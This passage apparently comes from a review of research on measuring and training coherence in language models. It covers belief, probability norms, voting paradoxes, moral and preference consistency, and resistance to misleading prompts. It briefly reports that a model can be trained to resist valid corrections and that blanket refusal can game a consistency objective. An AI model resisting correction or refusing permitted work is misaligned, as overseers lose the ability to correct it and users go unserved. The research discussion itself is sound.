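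The same equation applies to evidence that hasn't arrived yet. If Z is that evidence, a model's current probability for X should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after seeing each possible result. In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a predictive model of any kind could lose to a bettor by violating this rule. If D is the distance between the current and the expected future probabilities, a bettor who trades before and after the evidence arrives can make a guaranteed profit of at most D/(1 + D) of the model's initial wealth. With a current probability of 0.7 and an expected future one of 0.5, D is 0.2 and the maximum is a sixth. In their experiments, the data an inconsistent model selected for collection often depended on which of several supposedly equivalent formulas it used. Reason and colleagues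 call incoherence "a warning rather than a verdict", and they found that the harm from a wrong choice depended mainly on how accurate the model's predictions were.

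## What a score says about truth, belief and values

A low score looks like a reason not to rely on a model, but that inference rests on four premises:

1. The model's answers express beliefs.
2. The constraints are right.
3. The model ought to be coherent.
4. Coherence is evidence of truth, so incoherence is evidence of error.

Some uses of a score don't need all four premises. Someone who only wants to know whether a set of answers contains a mistake needs only the constraints to be right. A railway timetable has no beliefs, but it contains a mistake if it puts one train at two stations at the same minute, and a model's answers can be checked in the same way. The premises about belief and norms matter to someone who wants to criticise the model's reasoning or predict its behaviour from its answers.

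### Whether the answers are beliefs

*Are language models rational?* sets a stricter test for belief than the yes-or-no definition. Under this test, a state is a belief only if being false is enough to make it defective. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not.

By this test, a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs. Its internal states succeed if they help it assign the right probabilities to possible next words, even where the text is false. An internal model of the world wouldn't change this, because a simple but false picture of the world might predict the text better than a true one.

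Further training can make truth part of the standard, for example when human raters reward truthful answers. A camera could do the same, and so could training text selected for being true, though not text that merely happens to be true. The chat assistants most people use were trained with human raters, so the argument allows that the models researchers usually test may have beliefs. The paper acknowledges that raters reward what they think is true, which may be false. Raters also reward helpful or concise answers, and the test can't show which of these aims produced a particular answer.

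### Whether a model ought to be coherent

A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because standards of rationality apply to people and this person falls short of them. Those standards don't apply to a toaster, so it can't be irrational, and the paper's word for it is "arational". An incoherent model can be called irrational only if the standards apply to it as they do to a person.

One objection to expecting consistency from a model is that its training text, unlike the world people learn from, contains many contradictions, so a model that learns the text well should contradict itself too. *Are language models rational?* accepts this objection for models trained only on text, which it classes as arational. It rejects the objection for models trained with truthfulness as an aim, because contradictory beliefs can't all be true.

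The other objection is that a model has no credences, or degrees of belief, for the rules of probability to govern. Its probabilities are about the next word, and a word isn't a statement. The paper's solution is to ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, such as "yes" and "indeed", and of all those that dissent:

credence in p = assent / (assent + dissent).

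If assent has a total probability of 0.45 and dissent 0.15, the credence is 0.75. The formula excludes the other 0.40, which covers replies that do neither, such as a remark that an AI model can't discuss the subject. It also excludes replies such as "I am quite sure that p", so that a researcher can check separately whether the model's stated confidence matches its credence. The definition doesn't require the credences for a statement and its negation to add up to 1, so a model can break that rule. It covers only what a model reveals in its answers, and would fail for a model that lies.

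A 1998 proof by the philosopher James Joyce supports requiring these credences to obey the rules of probability. Unlike the Dutch-book argument, it doesn't depend on bets. Suppose a model's credences are 0.7 in A and 0.5 in "not A". The table compares the sum of their squared errors, as in the Brier score, with the sum for credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

| Credences in A and "not A" | If A is true | If A is false |
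|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Joyce proved that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are consistent credences that are closer to the truth whatever the facts are. If a model is meant to give accurate credences, this is a reason to make them consistent.

The paper concludes that models fine-tuned for truthfulness are subject to both logical and probabilistic norms of coherence. But a low score doesn't show that such a model is irrational, because the model is also supposed to learn its training text, and a contradiction may come from learning that text too well. To distinguish this cause from irrationality, researchers would have to train a model from scratch on text with a known amount of contradiction. Knowing the cause doesn't help someone who has received contradictory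 advice, but a developer would need to know it to choose between changing the text and changing the later training.

### Consistent authors and an inconsistent model

A model can learn contradictions from authors who never contradict themselves. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, trace this to a known problem with voting. Suppose three authors rank Ann, Ben and Cal by height:

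| Author | Tallest | Middle | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann | Ben | Cal |
| Second | Ben | Cal | Ann |
| Third | Cal | Ann | Ben |

Each author's ranking is consistent, but two of the three authors put Ann above Ben, two put Ben above Cal, and two put Cal above Ann. A model that gives the majority answer to each question therefore accepts three statements that can't all be true. This "discursive dilemma" arises only when the conflict involves at least three statements. Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge in a note that their definition of coherence doesn't cover such conflicts.

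Betz and Richardson tested the idea on 120 groups of 5, 15 or 25 simulated authors. Each author had a consistent ranking of some of 200 items and wrote short texts about it in an artificial language that can only describe which of two items ranks higher. A small model, trained from scratch on each group's 101,000 texts, then filled in the missing relation between pairs of items. Its probabilities were close to the authors' vote shares wherever most authors had expressed a view. Some models broke as many as one in five of the constraints on triples of statements, and models tended to break more when the authors' votes did (a correlation of 0.54). Betz and Richardson attribute the models' contradictions to vote counting because they see no other explanation, but the correlation accounts for only about 29% of the variation, so other causes could still play a large part.

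Whether the vote shares conflict depends on how a researcher interprets them. Betz and Richardson require the two lowest probabilities in such a triple to add up to no more than 1, but two shares of 2/3 add up to 4/3. The ordinary rules of probability only require all three to add up to no more than 2, and the shares add up to exactly 2. Each share is the probability that one of the three authors, picked at random, agrees with the statement. A model that reported the shares as probabilities would be consistent under those rules, and would contradict itself only if it turned each share into a yes or a no.

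Betz and Richardson then trained the models on their own writing for 600 rounds. In each round, they prompted a model with sentences it strongly accepted, had it continue the text, and trained it on the continuations it scored highest. These continuations often included conclusions drawn from earlier sentences, some of which the model had previously rated unlikely. Among models trained on 15 authors who held very different views and could express only a limited range of things, violations fell from about 15% to under 4%. More training on the authors' own texts didn't improve consistency nearly as much. The models' probabilities became more definite as training went on, after first becoming less definite in the overconfident models, so the improvement didn't come from probabilities moving toward 50%.

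The experiment can't show whether the models came closer to the truth, because no ranking in it is the true one. Betz and Richardson also leave open how many of the contradictions in ordinary models come from voting. Voting doesn't explain one of their own examples well. The 2019 model XLM-RoBERTa placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris and Paris north of Warsaw, but it is hard to believe that most authors who compare Paris with Warsaw put Paris further north.

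### What a contradiction proves

As the swallow example showed, consistency doesn't prove any answer right, but a contradiction means at least one answer is wrong if the constraints are true. In that case, the model must have at least as many errors as its repair distance, because the true answers are themselves a consistent set.

The repair distance is only a minimum for the number of wrong answers. Model A, which described a fish, has a repair distance of 0 but four wrong answers, while Model B, which described a bird with gills, has a repair distance of 1 and one wrong answer.

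Consistency can still be evidence of truth, though not proof, if a model's errors are independent. Suppose a model judges a statement correctly 80% of the time, and its negation also 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the two verdicts are consistent in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, and both are right in 0.64/0.68 = 94% of those. But if one false belief causes both errors, the verdicts are always consistent and still right only 80% of the time, so consistency doesn't make them more likely to be right. Independence is plausible for slips, such as miscounting the "nots" in a question, but much less plausible for misconceptions.

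Repairing answers to make them more consistent also raised accuracy in *BeliefBank* and ConCoRD, but hardly changed it in REFLEX. Potash found that larger gaps between probabilities went with larger errors, which better supports using incoherence as a warning of error than using coherence as a guarantee of accuracy.

### Coherent but cut off from the world

An old objection to coherence theories is that beliefs can fit together perfectly and have nothing to do with the world. Some philosophers, such as Brand Blanshard, avoided this objection by holding that truth consists in belonging to a coherent system. Thagard and Verbeurgt reject this view because they think a statement is true if it corresponds to a world outside anyone's mind. They use coherence to argue that such a world exists, since its existence best explains why different people have similar experiences in similar situations,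 why scientists can repeat each other's experiments, why they often don't get the results they hope for, and why technology based on science works.

Thagard and Verbeurgt accept that there is an independent world, so they need to explain how coherence could lead anyone to the truth about it. Their answer relies on the fact that explanatory coherence gives priority to observation and experiment. The world partly causes the results, so hypotheses that fit them well are more than inventions that fit each other. Thagard and Verbeurgt claim only that this gives "some confidence" that the hypotheses are true.

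This reply needs explanation as well as evidence. Suppose someone examines a swallow and reports that it has feathers and no gills, and Model A's answers must fit this report. Every fish has gills, so the model must reject "a swallow is a fish". But the four rules don't require it to accept "a swallow is a bird", since they allow an animal to be neither. The reason to favour "bird" is that it explains the feathers and the missing gills. In Thagard and Verbeurgt's theory, a hypothesis has a positive constraint with the evidence it explains, so the most coherent set includes it. Constraints made only from entailments and contradictions omit this explanatory link.

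The reply is harder to apply to a language model. When a model answers from memory that a swallow has no gills, it hasn't observed anything, even though someone could check this by looking. At best it passes on other people's observations, mixed with everything else they wrote. So to connect the model's answers to the world, priority has to go to statements from outside the model, not to its own answers about observable things.

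### Correct answers that collapse under pressure

A model that answers a question correctly every time may still change its answer when someone disagrees with it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading material to the prompt, accuracy fell to 33.8%. One question was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model always answered Marcelo Viana until the prompt showed other AI agents agreeing on Jacob Palis.

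Xu and colleagues suspected that a model gives up a fact more easily when it knows little else about the subject. For 2,000 questions, they wrote an average of about eight related questions each and calculated

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is the share of samples with the correct answer to the main question, and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours. If a model always gets the main question right and gets two neighbours right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is √0.36 = 0.6.

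They then took only the questions that a model always answered correctly, and compared the 35% that scored highest with the 35% that scored lowest. In one test, other agents discussed the question and misled the model. In the other, the misleading material came from a source such as a blog or an academic paper. The table gives the fall in accuracy as a percentage of its starting level.

| Model | Agents, low score | Agents, high score | Source, low score | Source, high score |
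|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.7 | 16.0 | 20.5 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.8 | 17.6 | 24.3 | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning version | 22.6 | 11.3 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 | 11.8 |

These open models are well behind current ones, but the pattern is the same in all four. The drop in accuracy was a third to a half smaller on questions with well-known neighbours. Asking for step-by-step reasoning sometimes made things worse, but asking the model to reconsider its answer usually helped.

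Xu and colleagues' score counts correct answers and doesn't check whether the answers fit together, though they describe it as a measure of coherence. A model with a detailed but entirely false picture of the Union's officers would score 0, even if the details were consistent. So the results show that a model holds on to a correct answer better when it knows more about the subject. To find out whether coherence also helps, researchers would have to compare questions for which the model answers the neighbouring questions equally accurately but with different numbers of contradictions.

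### When moral constraints are disputed

People can usually check a factual constraint against the facts, but when they disagree about values, they often disagree about the constraint itself. Thagard and Verbeurgt consider ethics a harder case for coherence than science, and their example is the judgment that people may eat some animals but not other people. Someone who accepts "it is permissible to eat pigs" and rejects "it is permissible to eat people" breaks a constraint only if there is no morally relevant difference between pigs and people. Most people would agree that two cases with no relevant difference should get the same verdict, but a researcher can't derive constraints from that principle until someone decides which differences are relevant.

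Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, tried to avoid disagreements between moral theories by testing consistency within each one. They wrote four scenarios and nine prompts for each, three in the spirit of deontology (which judges actions by duties and rules), three in the spirit of utilitarianism (outcomes) and three in the spirit of virtue ethics (character). They gave the 36 prompts to three small open models. AI agents and human annotators translated the answers into modal logic, which has symbols for what is necessary, possible, obligatory and permitted. The researchers then compared the three answers in each set in pairs.

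The highest reported contradiction rate, 78%, is for the deontological prompts in a single scenario, where 7 of 9 pairs conflicted. In that scenario, a woman with dementia asks every morning for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child says he is at the grocery store. Across the study, 19 of 108 pairs (18%) conflicted: 9 with the deontological prompts, 7 with the utilitarian prompts and 3 with the virtue prompts. Two thirds of the combinations of model, scenario and theory had no conflicts.

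Some pairs of answers counted as conflicts could both be true. In the dementia scenario, one of Llama 3.1 8B's answers was that the right choice depends on motives and consequences. Another was that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother, and on the long-term effects. Nokhiz and colleagues count this as a conflict because the two answers don't mean the same thing.

In another scenario, a library manager has to divide limited funds between busy branches and small ones. One prompt adds that small rural branches serve people who have no other internet access. Another adds that equal funding would overwhelm the busy branches and reduce total library use. These facts should matter to a utilitarian, so a model that leaned towards the small branches in one case and the busy ones in the other could be applying the theory correctly. But Nokhiz and colleagues describe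 the prompts as differing only in framing and phrasing. The model also called support for small branches "morally justifiable", which the translation into logic turned into a strict obligation, so the model's later tolerance of the alternative looked like a contradiction.

The conflict count doesn't match the worked example for virtue ethics. The example presents a conflict between two of Llama's answers about whether to dismiss a remorseful employee, but the results list no conflicts for Llama in that scenario.

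A weighted-constraint score would have missed most conflicts of this kind, and in the dementia example that would have been the right result. Most of the model's answers amounted to "it depends", so a researcher who needed a yes or no would have recorded many of them as undecided. The score could detect a conflict between accepting "the manager must fund all branches equally" and accepting "the manager may put the busy branches first" for the same case with the same facts, but it couldn't show whether two cases are the same in every way that matters.

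### Preferences that should rise together

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found a better way to get moral constraints, because the models they tested accept most of the constraints it produces. If a model prefers outcome A to outcome B, and prefers an improved version of A to A itself, it should normally prefer the improved version to B. Ajayi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write "ladders" of seven versions of an outcome, from worst to best. A ladder might start with a poor-quality generator and end with an excellent one. People checked the ladders, and GPT-5.5 tested whether each step was a real improvement. These checks left 100 ladders.

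Each version was paired with each of 30 other outcomes 20 times, with the order of the two options reversed in half the trials. For each ladder and competing outcome, this gives a curve of seven win rates that should never fall as the version improves. The table gives some results for 16 configurations, in percent.

| Model | Prefers the better of two versions | Curves that never fall | Curves with a significant trend |
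|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning on | 98.2 | 80.1 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning on | 99.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 99.4 | 58.6 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 99.0 | 41.3 | 77.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning on | 98.5 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano, reasoning off | 95.8 | 25.3 | 86.1 |
| GLM-4.5 before fine-tuning | not tested | 10.1 | 87.4 |
| Average of all configurations | 97.3 | 59.5 | 77.2 |

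This is stronger evidence than the moral scenarios because, as the first column shows, the models almost always agreed on which version was better when they compared two directly. A falling curve therefore conflicts with the models' own preferences, not just with the researchers' opinion.

Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4 more than extra size did, and the middle size was the most consistent. But for the fine-tuned GLM-4.5, turning reasoning on reduced the share of curves that never fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

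A single lost trial out of 20 is enough to make a curve fall and so fail the test. But a flat curve passes, so a model can do well by ignoring the improvements. This seems to explain part of the best result, from Opus 4.6 with reasoning, which had the largest share of curves that never fell but the smallest share with a significant trend. At least 22% of its curves must have passed without showing a clear response to the quality of the outcome, much as one-way rules can be satisfied emptily.

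Ajayi and colleagues also found fewer failures on ladders about life and species than on those about personal freedom or religion, and suggested that models reproduce moral disagreements in their training text. The evidence is limited, because those three categories contain only four, three and one of the 100 ladders.

A weighted-constraint score would have found these failures only if it had included the improved versions of the outcomes and checked more than two preferences at a time. The outcomes came from earlier research by Mazeika and colleagues, who found that models' preferences between them were largely free of cycles. A score based on the same fixed list would have given the same result, since the list didn't include the improved versions. Rating pairs of preferences would also have missed the failures, because any two of "improved A over A", "A over B" and "B over improved A" are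 compatible, though all three form a cycle like the one in the height example.

With the ladders included, a researcher could write six one-way rules for each curve, of the form "if this version beats B, so does the next one up". These would catch any fall that turns a win into a loss, but they would miss a fall from 95% to 90%, because both count as wins. The share of rules satisfied would also look high. If 40.5% of the curves broke one of their six rules and the others broke none, the share would be 1 − 0.405/6, or 93%. Inequalities between the win rates would show the smaller falls and their sizes.

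### Training for consistency

Pres and colleagues argue that developers should train models for consistency as well as measure it. They point out that ordinary training doesn't compare a model's answers with each other, and that checking whether two answers conflict is much easier than writing the right answer and often needs no outside source of truth. They hope a model that could describe its own behaviour accurately would be easier to audit, which might be worth some loss of accuracy. They don't want perfect consistency, and they leave open when it would make models too rigid for tasks that need flexibility.

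One version of their proposal is to maximise

L + λ × the average of φ,

where L is the ordinary training objective, φ is 0 when a group of answers is consistent and −1 when it isn't, and λ sets how much consistency counts. They keep L "to prevent trivial solutions". Suppose a helpful model earns 0.8 on L and contradicts itself in 10% of groups, while a model that refuses every question earns 0 and never contradicts itself. The helpful model's total is 0.8 − 0.1λ, so refusing becomes the better strategy only when λ is above 8. Another safeguard they suggest is to add consistency training at the end and penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

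These safeguards work against empty answers but not false ones. If a misconception is common in the training text, a model can repeat it in every context and still do well on both L and φ.

Training can also make a model ignore evidence that should change its answers. Xu and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-32B 100 new facts, then trained it to give the same answers whatever related or irrelevant text came before the question. Its accuracy under pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. But this method would protect a false answer just as well, and they warn that someone could use it to make a model resist valid corrections.

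A score also becomes weaker evidence once developers train on it. Training on if–then rules made Llama 2 much worse at negation, so a developer who trains for consistency needs to test the model on other kinds of constraint and on questions with known answers.

For values, someone would also have to decide which constraints should be used as training targets. A model trained to give the same verdict on every version of the library question would get a higher score, but it would learn to ignore whether equal funding overwhelms the busy branches.
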